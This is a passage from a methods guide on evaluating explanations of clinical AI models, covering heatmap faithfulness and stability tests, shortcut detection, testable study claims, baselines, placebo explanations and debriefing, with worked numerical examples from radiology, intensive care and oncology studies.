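A poor overlap score is also hard to interpret. Saporta and colleagues point out that the model may have relied on the wrong region, the heatmap may misrepresent what the model relied on, or both. *MedicalPatchNet* adds a case in which the score can be poor without either problem. Radiologists asked to mark an enlarged heart outline the whole heart, whereas a heatmap method typically highlights only the edges that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one.

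Overlap is therefore the right test of the claim that the heatmap shows where the disease is. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to make that claim train a network to locate disease directly. But as a test of explanation, overlap mostly measures plausibility, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, classifies it that way.

### Small changes and rival methods

To test stability, a team makes a change that should not matter, such as slightly brightening the film, and confirms that the model's output barely changes, say from 0.82 to 0.81. Then it compares the heatmaps from before and after. If each marks 60 square centimetres and they share 50, their intersection over union (IoU) is 50/70, or 0.71. If they share only 15, it is 15/105, or 0.14, and the explanation shown to the radiologist would depend on the machine's exposure setting.

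*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can differ even for the same data and model. LIME and RISE, for example, rely on random masks, so two runs never match exactly. Using more masks reduces this variation but takes more computing time. Passing a stability test means little by itself, because a method that highlighted the same patch on every image would be perfectly stable, so a method has to pass the scrambling test as well.

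A harsher test is whether the heatmaps stay similar when the model is retrained. Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the heatmaps for the same pneumothorax films. The similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.18 for SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of an image, and 0.64 for XRAI. This is not necessarily a defect, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. But a hospital that updates its model should expect the heatmaps to change and repeat the checks.

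Explanation methods can also give different explanations for the same prediction. A simple way to measure their agreement is to count how many of their top three factors they share. If one method attributes an alert to breathing rate, oxygen level and heart rate, and another attributes it to breathing rate, age and length of stay, they share one of three.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.10 for each degree of temperature and by 0.01 for each year of age, and the patient has an average temperature but is 80 in a population that averages 60. A gradient method ranks temperature first because 0.10 is larger than 0.01. SHAP measures the difference from a typical patient, so it gives temperature 0 and age +0.20. Both are correct about the model. Agreement doesn't prove that two methods are right either, since they may share a flaw.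 But low agreement means that a study's result could depend on which method the team picks, so the team should choose one and justify the choice before it recruits anyone.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care whether they mind when explanations disagree. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger a deterioration alarm. Each alert came with explanations from two methods, each listing three factors. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method didn't list that sign at all. For another patient, both methods listed the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

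The mismatch between methods mostly didn't bother the clinicians, provided the alert was accurate. They intended to examine the patient anyway, and some said that different evidence often leads to the same decision. That is reasonable, but Rahman and colleagues had deliberately chosen only correct alerts. On a real ward, nobody knows at the time whether an alert is correct, and an explanation matters most when it isn't. The interviews also recorded opinions about a desktop prototype rather than decisions. They do suggest that a mismatch won't necessarily put clinicians off, so developers can't count on clinicians to complain about a bad explanation.

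### Why looking sensible is not a pass mark

One doctor in those interviews preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". Most people judge an explanation by whether it matches what they already believe, which is a poor way to choose between methods.

Suppose the pneumonia model relied on the lungs in 80 of 100 films and on the "portable" label in the other 20. A faithful explanation method marks the label in those 20 films. A panel of radiologists judges those 20 explanations wrong, so the method scores 80% for plausibility, while an unfaithful method that always marks the lungs scores 100%. A team that chooses the higher-scoring method gives clinicians the one that hides all 20 faults. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this the pitfall of plausibility. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022)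 notes that researchers commonly evaluate a method by showing a few examples that look reasonable but may be cherry-picked.

The problem is worse when the model's prediction is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the prediction is right. If a model mistakes a harmless shadow for pneumonia, the most plausible heatmap is therefore the most likely to persuade the radiologist that the shadow is pneumonia. Researchers have studied this danger directly by giving clinicians deliberately biased models.

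Making plausibility one of the checks would select for methods that hide faults, though two papers give reasons to consider how people respond to an explanation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that the users its researchers observed found technically correct explanations unintelligible and never asked how the algorithm worked. It argues that such users may be better served by explanations that fit their context than by strict fidelity to the model. *Unifying VXAI* keeps plausibility on its list of desirable properties, partly because it helps people accept and interpret an explanation. An explanation that no clinician can follow is useless however faithful it is, which is a reason to test whether clinicians understand a method after it has passed the faithfulness checks.

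### Whether explanations reveal hidden shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a faithful heatmap of a faulty model looks wrong enough for someone to notice. The researchers built faulty models on purpose. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to classify bone age. To confirm that the network had learned to rely on the tag, they added it to clean films from other age groups. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of those films switched to the pre-puberty class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

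When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged films, the heatmaps marked it. But the heatmaps also tended to give false alarms, marking the tag even when the model was normal and ignored it. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a visible tag, none of the heatmap methods revealed it reliably. On ordinary films without the tag, which are all a team has if it doesn't know what to look for, the explanations gave no clear sign of a problem.

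The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median answer for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with them, so explanations made people less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject the model. Even among participants warned about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 only for those given a concept-based explanation. The models classified dog breeds and the participants were not clinicians, so the results may not apply to radiologists. A radiologist knows far better than a layperson which parts of a film should matter, but may know less about how models fail.

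*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the negative conclusion. It uses a different score, which also compares explanations from faulty and sound models, and concludes that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Both results can be true if a statistical comparison picks up information in the explanations that a person looking at a single heatmap misses.

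If a team can name a possible shortcut, it can test for it more directly, without an explanation method. For example, it can erase the "portable" label from the film and see whether the output stays at 0.82. The team should test every cue it can think of this way, including tubes, scanner types and text markers, before it shows the model to anyone.

### Checking written reasoning

A written explanation is more persuasive than a heatmap, and it can be even less tied to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Its text will sound right, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

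The deletion test can be adapted to written reasoning by removing the evidence that the text cites. The *CheXthought* experiment, in which models described findings on X-rays they had not been given, is a crude version. A more precise test is to erase the shadow that the reasoning mentions and run the model again. If it still reports "consolidation in the right lower lobe", the sentence did not come from that part of the film.

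A second check is to edit the reasoning and let the model finish from there, which tests whether the answer depends on the text. *Position, Not Provenance* found that earlier medical work had not addressed this question. Suppose a team changes "consolidation in the right lower lobe" to "the lungs are clear" in 100 cases that the model had called pneumonia. If the model drops the diagnosis in 70 of them, the text usually influences the answer. If it drops the diagnosis in only 5, the text has little influence, and clinicians should not treat it as the basis for the prediction. Neither result is conclusive. The model may keep a diagnosis because the image still supports it, and an answer that follows the edited text does not prove that the original text was complete.

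### From computed scores to clinicians

A good score on these checks may not lead to better decisions. Nicolson and colleagues argue that such metrics cannot show how people will respond. In their ultrasound study, all ten clinicians used the same model and the same type of explanation, so any computed score would have been the same for each of them. But when the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% and another's fell from 97% to 69%.

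A score could still predict the average effect across clinicians. To test this directly, researchers could give clinicians several methods with known scores and see whether the better-scoring ones help more. The existing scores conflict with one another. In one chest X-ray study, Grad-CAM was the best of seven methods at locating disease. In a second, it passed the scrambling test but did worse than a fixed picture, and in a third it did worse than a random mask. These scores can't all be good predictors of how well radiologists will do with Grad-CAM.

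For this reason, a team should use the checks to exclude methods, not to rank those that pass. It can start with the scrambling test, which is quick and needs no expert, and then run the deletion and stability tests. The check against outlines can come last because radiologists have to draw them. The team should also write down its pass marks before seeing any results. The heatmaps from the scrambled model are worth keeping because they may later serve as placebo explanations.

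## Stating what the explanation is supposed to improve

Even after an explanation method passes the computer checks, researchers need to state its purpose specifically enough that an experiment could show the method has failed. "Helping clinicians understand the model" is too vague.

A testable claim names the user, the decision, the moment of use, the outcome and the smallest effect worth having. It can follow a template:

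> When a *user* makes a *decision* at a given *moment*, adding the *explanation* to the AI's prediction will change an *outcome* by at least the *smallest worthwhile effect*, compared with the prediction alone.

For the pneumonia model, it might read:

> When emergency doctors decide at night whether to start antibiotics, before a radiologist has read the X-ray, showing them a heatmap with the pneumonia probability will raise the share of wrong predictions they reject by at least 10 percentage points, compared with showing the probability alone.

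If any part of the claim changes, the study has to change too. Radiologists read films better than emergency doctors do, so a result from one group may not hold for the other. A heatmap shown with the film affects where the doctor looks first, while one shown after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis works more like a second opinion. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* also recommends that evaluations specify the user, task and decision.

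The team should choose the smallest worthwhile effect with the people who would use or pay for the tool, because the choice means weighing the tool's benefits against the time and money it takes. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year and the model is wrong on 2,000 of them. If a heatmap leads doctors to reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong predictions, they avoid 200 errors. If it also adds six seconds to each X-ray, it takes up about 33 hours of their time, or ten minutes per error avoided, which most hospitals would gladly accept. If the gain is only one point, each avoided error takes 100 minutes, and the hospital might do better to pay for more radiologists' time.

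The claim also needs a limit on harm. In this hospital the model is right on the other 18,000 films. If the heatmap made doctors reject 2 percentage points more of those right predictions, they would make 360 new errors, more than the 200 they avoided. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the heatmap stops being worthwhile when that increase reaches about 1.1 points.

### Five purposes and the studies they need

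Evidence that an explanation serves one purpose doesn't show that it serves another.

| Purpose | Study it needs | Main outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catching a wrong prediction | Reader study that includes enough of the model's mistakes | Share of wrong predictions that clinicians reject |
| Accepting a right prediction | Reader study with cases that clinicians often get wrong alone | Share of right predictions that clinicians accept |
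| Choosing treatment | Randomised vignette study, then a trial in live care | Quality of the treatment chosen, then patients' health |
| Informing the patient | Study with patients, ideally in real consultations | What patients understand, and whether their choice fits their priorities |
| Auditing a model before purchase | Experiment in which buyers examine sound models and deliberately faulty ones | Share of faulty models rejected and of sound models accepted |

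A more convincing explanation can help clinicians accept correct predictions but can also keep them from catching wrong ones. A study therefore has to report both outcomes, even if its claim concerns only one.

Helping clinicians choose treatment is a separate purpose, because feature scores describe the model, not the illness. In the invented example, the patient's temperature added 0.12 to the pneumonia score. Paracetamol would lower the temperature and probably the model's output, but it wouldn't treat the infection. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, warn that clinicians may mistake the correlations behind an explanation for causes. A vignette study can show whether doctors make this mistake, but a trial is needed to find out whether patients do better.

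Patients have different questions from radiologists. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. When an explanation is meant to inform a shared decision, the editorial calls for patients to take part in the evaluation, and doctors' opinions of the explanation's clarity cannot replace their participation.

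In an audit, the users are a purchasing committee or the hospital's data scientists, who make one decision about the model instead of thousands about patients. The experiment in which 200 people judged faulty and normal dog-breed models had roughly the right design for testing whether explanations help with an audit. A hospital would want to repeat it with medical models and the people who advise on purchases.

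### Asking clinicians what they want

Interviews are a good way to fill in the first parts of the template. The most useful questions are about past events, such as the last time the software disagreed with the radiologist and what the radiologist did next. Asking people what they would like is easier but gives less usable answers.

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 30-question survey of 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from hospitals in one metropolitan area. Of the 46, 42 called explainability a prerequisite for trusting a model, but most also said that a model without explanations could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. Both answers can be sincere, since people use tools they don't fully trust. But a team that had asked only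 about trust would have concluded that explanations were indispensable.

Other answers are more helpful for design. Among radiologists with more than ten years' experience, 86% wanted explanations to use standard scoring systems, such as the one for grading breast images. None of the trainees chose that option. Because the two groups have different expectations, the team should probably pick one or plan to analyse them separately. Heatmaps were popular with both groups. Counterfactual explanations were the least popular option, chosen by only a third of respondents. Respondents may not want counterfactuals, or they may only be unfamiliar with them, as about half had no significant experience with machine learning.

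The survey can also help a team choose which decision the explanation should improve. Respondents mostly wanted help with managing workflow, routine diagnostic tasks and flagging urgent findings. Very few selected help with rare or difficult cases, though some wrote elsewhere on the form that they hoped for such help but weren't sure a model could give it. A team planning to test explanations on rare diseases should find out whether its own users don't want this help, or want it but aren't sure a model can give it.

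Ketabi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they asked too little about trust. They also regret not offering the model's confidence in its prediction as a form of explanation. Most respondents said that if a model contradicted them they would look for more information before deciding, and 26 said they would study its explanations. An experiment would be needed to test whether they would do so at the end of a long list of films, and whether it would lead them to the right answer.

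Between the interviews and that experiment, the team runs a pilot with four or five clinicians and a dozen cases. This can show whether clinicians take red on a heatmap to mean "disease here" or "this area affected the output", and whether the explanation appears too late to affect their decisions. The pilot is far too small to estimate the explanation's effect, so a slightly worse result among five clinicians is not a reason to drop the study.

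### How much an explanation could add

For some decisions, no explanation can help much. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to measure how much any explanation could help. They describe a decision by the available actions (a), the unknown state of the world (s), the prior probability of each state, and a utility function u(a, s) that scores each action in each state. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. The score is 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient without it, and 0.5 for no biopsy.

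An ideal decision-maker who knows only how common the disease is will choose the same action for everyone. With E standing for the average, the score is:

R_∅ = max_a E[u(a, s)]

If the ideal decision-maker can also make perfect use of each patient's data, x, the best action can differ between patients, and the score is:

R_X = E_x[ max_a E[u(a, s) | x] ]

Suppose, for example, that 40% of patients have the disease. Giving everyone a biopsy scores 0.40 and giving nobody one scores 0.50, so R_∅ is 0.50. Now suppose the scans divide patients into two equal groups, one where 70% have the disease and one where 10% do. The best policy is to biopsy only the first group. This scores 0.70 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, so R_X is the average, 0.60.

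Real doctors won't read the scans perfectly. Suppose that, with the scan and the prediction but no explanation, they biopsy 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group. Then 58% of the patients they biopsy have the disease, and the doctors' average score is 0.54. If they biopsy 90% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group when they also have an explanation, their average score is 0.57.

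| Quantity | Formula | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretic value: the most that anyone could gain from the patient's data | R_X − R_∅ | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value: the part that clinicians' own decisions don't already capture | R_X − R_H | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural value: what clinicians actually gain from the explanation | B − B_¬E | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

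R_H is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows only what the clinicians decided without the explanation. B and B_¬E are the clinicians' average scores with and without the explanation. In this example R_H and B_¬E are equal, but R_H would be higher if the clinicians' decisions were informative but badly calibrated, for instance if they biopsied far too many patients. The behavioural value is the incremental effect, measured in units of utility. Here the explanation produced half of the available gain of 0.06.

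Neither of the first two quantities depends on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the patient's data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the method computes the explanation from those two things. A heatmap can help a radiologist only because radiologists overlook some of what the image shows. The proof assumes that the user has all the data the model uses. If a risk score draws on records that the doctor hasn't seen, its explanation may well give the doctor new information.

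The opposite problem is more common in medicine. Doctors can learn things from examining the patient that aren't in the model's data, so the true ceiling may be higher than R_X. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the clinicians' decisions to the model's data and checking whether the ideal score rises. If it does, the higher score becomes the ceiling.

Guo and colleagues also tried the biopsy example on a large set of real hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so explanations had some room to improve decisions. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the human decisions had captured almost none of the available value. But no doctor made those decisions directly. They were derived by running a rule-based program over written radiology reports, so the figure may reflect the program more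 than the radiologists.

Their reanalysis of two older experiments with text used real human decisions. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible value. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, although heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained very little information that the participants hadn't already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues write that their framework would have predicted this disappointing result. But they made the calculation after the result was known, so a prediction made before a study would be better evidence.

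They advise running a pilot without explanations first. If clinicians given only the prediction already perform close to the ceiling, the team can choose a harder task or save its money. Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on the framework, adds that a finding of "no effect" is hard to interpret without these benchmarks, because the explanation may have been useless or the task may have left no room for improvement.

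The calculation is only as good as the utility function, which may leave out something a patient cares about, such as staying well enough for a wedding. An explanation that brings this up could be valuable and still lower the measured score. When a reader raised a similar point in a comment on the post, Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover decisions whose goals researchers have specified wrongly. This is a modest concern for diagnosis but a serious one for shared decisions about treatment.

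### Headroom when the AI is good, and when it is far better

A cruder estimate of the room for improvement needs only the clinician's accuracy and the AI's. Suppose the clinician is right in 75% of cases and the AI in 85%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% of cases, and at least one is right in the other 96.25%. A clinician who always chose the right answer when either was right would therefore reach 96.25% accuracy, the highest possible from choosing between the two.

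Errors are rarely independent, because a faint shadow is hard for everyone. If the clinician is also wrong on 60% of the AI's mistakes, both are wrong in 9% of cases and the ceiling drops to 91%. If the clinician is wrong on all of them, the ceiling is 85%, and no way of choosing between the two answers can beat the AI alone. (An explanation might occasionally do better by helping the clinician notice something that both had missed.)

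Getting near the ceiling is difficult. In a yes-or-no task with independent errors, the clinician and the AI disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the AI is right in about 65% of those. A clinician who resolves fewer than 65% of disagreements correctly would be more accurate accepting every prediction. If clinicians already reach 88% accuracy with the prediction alone, an explanation can add at most 8.25 percentage points before they reach the 96.25% ceiling.

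The calculation changes when the AI is much more accurate than the physician. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. On very hard published cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. If their errors were independent, at least one of the two would be right in about 89% of cases, only 6 percentage points more than the AI alone. When only one was right, it would be the AI about nine times out of ten. A physician who overruled the system whenever its explanation seemed unconvincing would probably make the diagnoses less accurate.

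In that situation, physicians gain most by accepting the system's correct diagnoses. A physician whose accuracy rose from 36% to 83% would gain 47 points, and the prediction alone might be enough to achieve most of that. An explanation could still help by persuading physicians to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise dismiss, helping them choose a treatment, or giving the patient an account of the diagnosis. Catching the system's mistakes would still be worthwhile, since 17% of these cases is a lot of patients, but physicians would need to identify them with very few false alarms, and an extra test might do that better than an explanation.

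The gap may be smaller in practice. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, points out that specialists usually handle such cases and that the comparison didn't include them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. The gap was narrower on more ordinary emergency cases, at 80% against 47%, but still wide enough for the same reasoning to apply.

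### Whether clinical AI needs explanations at all

Some critics would skip the explanation and test the model more thoroughly. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argued that medicine has always relied on treatments whose mechanisms nobody understands well, provided careful trials show they work. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would harm some patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, recommended rigorously validating performance instead and cautioned against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

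An obvious reply is that a model's test results don't hold up in new settings as well as a drug's do. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite a model for diabetic eye disease that beat specialists in development. When it was used in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many images ungradable. They answer that this is a problem with the model and its training data, which openness about development can reveal. That seems right, since explaining each prediction would not have fixed the lighting, and a trial in the hospital did expose the problem. Their review of 34 papers on the wider dispute over explainability found no consensus and no trend over time.

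Validation is also limited, because it can show a doctor that a model is right for, say, 85% of patients but not whether a particular patient is among the other 15%. Defenders of explainable AI hope that explanations will help doctors recognize those cases. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) accepted some of the critics' concerns about reliability but still called explainability central to how people work with these systems.

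*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for these explanations. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model computes, but human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and people still rely on them. They argue that an approximate explanation can still help clinicians predict how a model will behave, justify their decisions and decide more accurately. The argument is logically sound, and it answers critics who reject explanations for not being perfectly faithful to the model, but whether explanations make clinicians more accurate is an empirical question.

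Hatherley and colleagues' main evidence is Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, which reports one experiment with factory workers and another with radiologists. Hatherley and colleagues correctly report that radiologists with heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than radiologists with the prediction alone. They say this was because experts followed the AI more when it was right and overruled it more when it was wrong. The factory workers did both, but radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the right predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) and overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the model was wrong on only about five of the 50 films, so this is weak evidence that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors, and it doesn't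 support the claim that heatmaps made them better.

The study therefore supports the claim that heatmaps help radiologists accept correct predictions. That benefit is a counterexample to the claim that post hoc explanations never help. A hospital that wants heatmaps to help its radiologists catch the model's mistakes needs evidence from a different study.

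## Choosing what to compare the explanation with

Researchers can attribute better decisions to an explanation only if nothing else differs between the conditions. Many studies instead compare clinicians who have no AI with clinicians who have both a prediction and an explanation.

### Why "no AI" is the wrong baseline

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, trained models on records of patients with advanced lung cancer. One model uses nine routine items, such as blood results and where the cancer has spread, to predict whether immunotherapy will at least stop the disease from progressing. To test its usefulness, the researchers asked 20 oncologists, half of them lung-cancer specialists, to judge 10 patients each. The oncologists first judged each patient from the clinical data, with a CT image and a pathology slide where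 available. They judged the same patients again with the model's prediction and SHAP charts showing how much each item raised or lowered that prediction.

Sensitivity, here the share of responding patients whom the oncologists expected to respond, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Both changes were statistically significant, but in the second round the oncologists had both the prediction and the SHAP charts, and were looking at each patient for the second time. The prediction alone might have improved their results just as much. Agreement between specialists and non-specialists also rose, from 0.11 to 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, as it would if both groups moved towards the same prediction.

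The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because 65 of the 100 patients responded, so an oncologist who expected everyone to respond would also have been right 65% of the time. Judging by the published figures, the oncologists predicted a response in about 72% of assessments without the AI and 83% with it, and with the AI they recognised slightly fewer of the patients who did not respond. The AI may mainly have made them more optimistic.

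Unlike the lung-cancer study, the study of 35 neurosurgeons by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had a prediction-only condition, so it could separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the prediction. The surgeons graded brain tumours called gliomas on 25 MRI scans. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the heatmaps added only another 0.8. If every surgeon read every scan, those 0.8 points amount to a net gain of seven correct readings out of 875. Ud Din and colleagues report that the heatmaps also prompted some surgeons to change their minds, and that 31% of those changes were incorrect.

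The SHAP charts may have helped the oncologists more than the heatmaps helped the surgeons, but showing this would require an arm in which clinicians see predictions without explanations. Comparing the full package with no AI still makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to buy the package, but it can't show whether the version with explanations is worth paying extra for.

### Keeping the prediction the same

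The prediction-only arm is a fair baseline only if it shows the same predictions as the explanation arm. This is easy with heatmaps, which the software computes after the prediction, but harder with language models, because asking for an explanation can change the answer.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group, with 24 radiologists, worked without AI. The other three groups each saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in a different format.

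| Format of the advice | Radiologists | Cases in which the advice was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points |

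Radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it answered plainly. Suppose only one case had the right advice in one format and the wrong advice in the other, and radiologists solved it 90% of the time with the right advice and 30% of the time with the wrong advice. The better advice would then raise their average over the 20 cases by 3 points, even if seeing the reasoning made no difference.

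Spitzer and colleagues left this difference in deliberately, because a hospital that changes its prompt will get both the new format and the new answers. That is a good reason if the aim is to choose a prompt. To isolate the effect of the format, they had to adjust the results afterwards, and the adjustments disagree:

- A regression that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct still favoured the reasoning. The odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high as with the plain diagnosis (P = 0.016).
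- When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the plain diagnosis was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (P = 0.081).
- When they adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts, 2.5 points of the advantage remained. This adjustment probably removes too much, since spending longer on a fuller text may be part of how reasoning helps.

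The most direct check kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases the reasoning had no significant benefit. Radiologists who saw it were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those who saw five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this check discards the cases in which the AI's help mattered most, and scores that high also leave little room for improvement. The check therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless, but the case for the reasoning now depends on a regression and its assumptions about how much a right diagnosis helps. That regression would have been unnecessary if all three formats had given identical advice.

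Their suggestion that the reasoning worked by helping radiologists to recognise GPT-4's errors is also only partly supported. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 30.4% of the time with the reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time with the plain diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The reasoning therefore did not protect them from errors any better than the plain diagnosis did. It looks protective only when compared with the list of five, where radiologists adopted a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time.

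A team can avoid these problems by generating the step-by-step answer once, saving it, and showing the prediction-only group the same answer with the reasoning removed. The answer needs to be saved because a language model can give a different diagnosis each time it runs. For prototype networks and other models with built-in explanations, the prediction-only group should use the same network with its explanation hidden, since a different network would make different mistakes. Both groups should also see the same probability, wording and screen layout.

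### Placebo explanations

Even when the predictions are identical, an explanation can change decisions for reasons unrelated to its content. It may lead the clinician to spend longer on the case or make the software seem more competent. Researchers can test for this by comparing the explanation with a placebo, such as random highlighting. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random highlighting produced most of the gain, and only about 3 points depended on highlighting the right words.

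In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested their model, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians, four of them junior, chose doses for 40 patients three times, first unaided, then with the model's dose, and finally with that dose and a list of the factors that had raised or lowered it. The researchers compared each dose with one recommended by a panel of three specialists.

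The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 with the model's dose and 0.89 with the explanation added. Their confidence also rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. The two reductions in error were almost the same size (0.13 and 0.12 units), and neither was significant by itself, though the total was. These figures don't support the contrast that He and colleagues draw when they conclude that the dose alone contributed little to accuracy and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. The benefit was concentrated among the junior clinicians.

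In 10 cases, He and colleagues replaced the real list with a false one without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the contributions, so a high blood glucose reading, for example, might appear with the number that belonged to the patient's age. Specialists then checked that no item described a rare but plausible situation. With the false lists, the explanations improved a combined score of accuracy and confidence by less, and sometimes lowered it. Junior clinicians were especially susceptible.

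Clinicians were evidently reading the lists at least some of the time. But the specialists' check ensured that these explanations were medically wrong, so they are closer to misinformation than to a placebo. They show what a bad explanation can do, but we can't tell from them how much effect an explanation with no useful information would have had. The combined score also makes it hard to tell whether the doses got worse or the clinicians only became less sure of them.

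A good placebo looks real and carries no information, but also doesn't steer the clinician towards a mistake. That combination is difficult to achieve:

- A heatmap from a model with scrambled weights may look so speckled that a radiologist notices something is wrong.
- Another patient's heatmap looks real, but it may mark healthy lung.
- The fixed picture that Arun and colleagues made by averaging disease outlines looks reasonable and reveals nothing about the model's reasons. But it located pneumonia better than most real heatmaps did, so it might genuinely help.

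The team should match the placebo to the real explanation in size, colour and number of factors, and use the pilot to find out whether clinicians can tell them apart.

A placebo explanation can make clinicians less accurate, so it can't replace the prediction-only arm. Suppose clinicians are right 80% of the time with the prediction alone, 77% with a placebo and 81% with the real explanation. The real explanation beats the placebo by 4 points but improves on the prediction alone by only 1, because the placebo lowered accuracy by 3 points.

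### Deception and debriefing

Placebo explanations involve deceiving the participants. He and colleagues did not tell the clinicians that some explanations were faulty, or explicitly say that the same patients were appearing again, and their article describes no debriefing. The cases came from existing records, so the experiment did not endanger those patients, but it did pose a risk to the clinicians and, indirectly, to their later patients. For example, a doctor with one year's experience could have come away with a wrong idea of what should raise an insulin dose.

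A team can reduce the deception by warning clinicians in the consent form that some explanations may be wrong, without saying which. But the warning may make clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case the study will underestimate how often a bad explanation misleads them. Concealing the placebo completely is more realistic but harder to justify, so a team that wants to do it should explain to the ethics committee why a warning would spoil the result.

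In either case, researchers should tell clinicians afterwards which explanations were false, show them the real ones, and let them withdraw their data. Clinicians who learn about the placebo early may tell colleagues who haven't taken part yet, so researchers will want to wait until the last session is over. A delay of a few weeks is probably tolerable for heatmaps on archived X-rays, but it is harder to defend for insulin doses, because a junior doctor may prescribe insulin the next morning. Researchers should not use placebo explanations in live care, where they could mislead a doctor about a real patient.

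### How much to explain, and when

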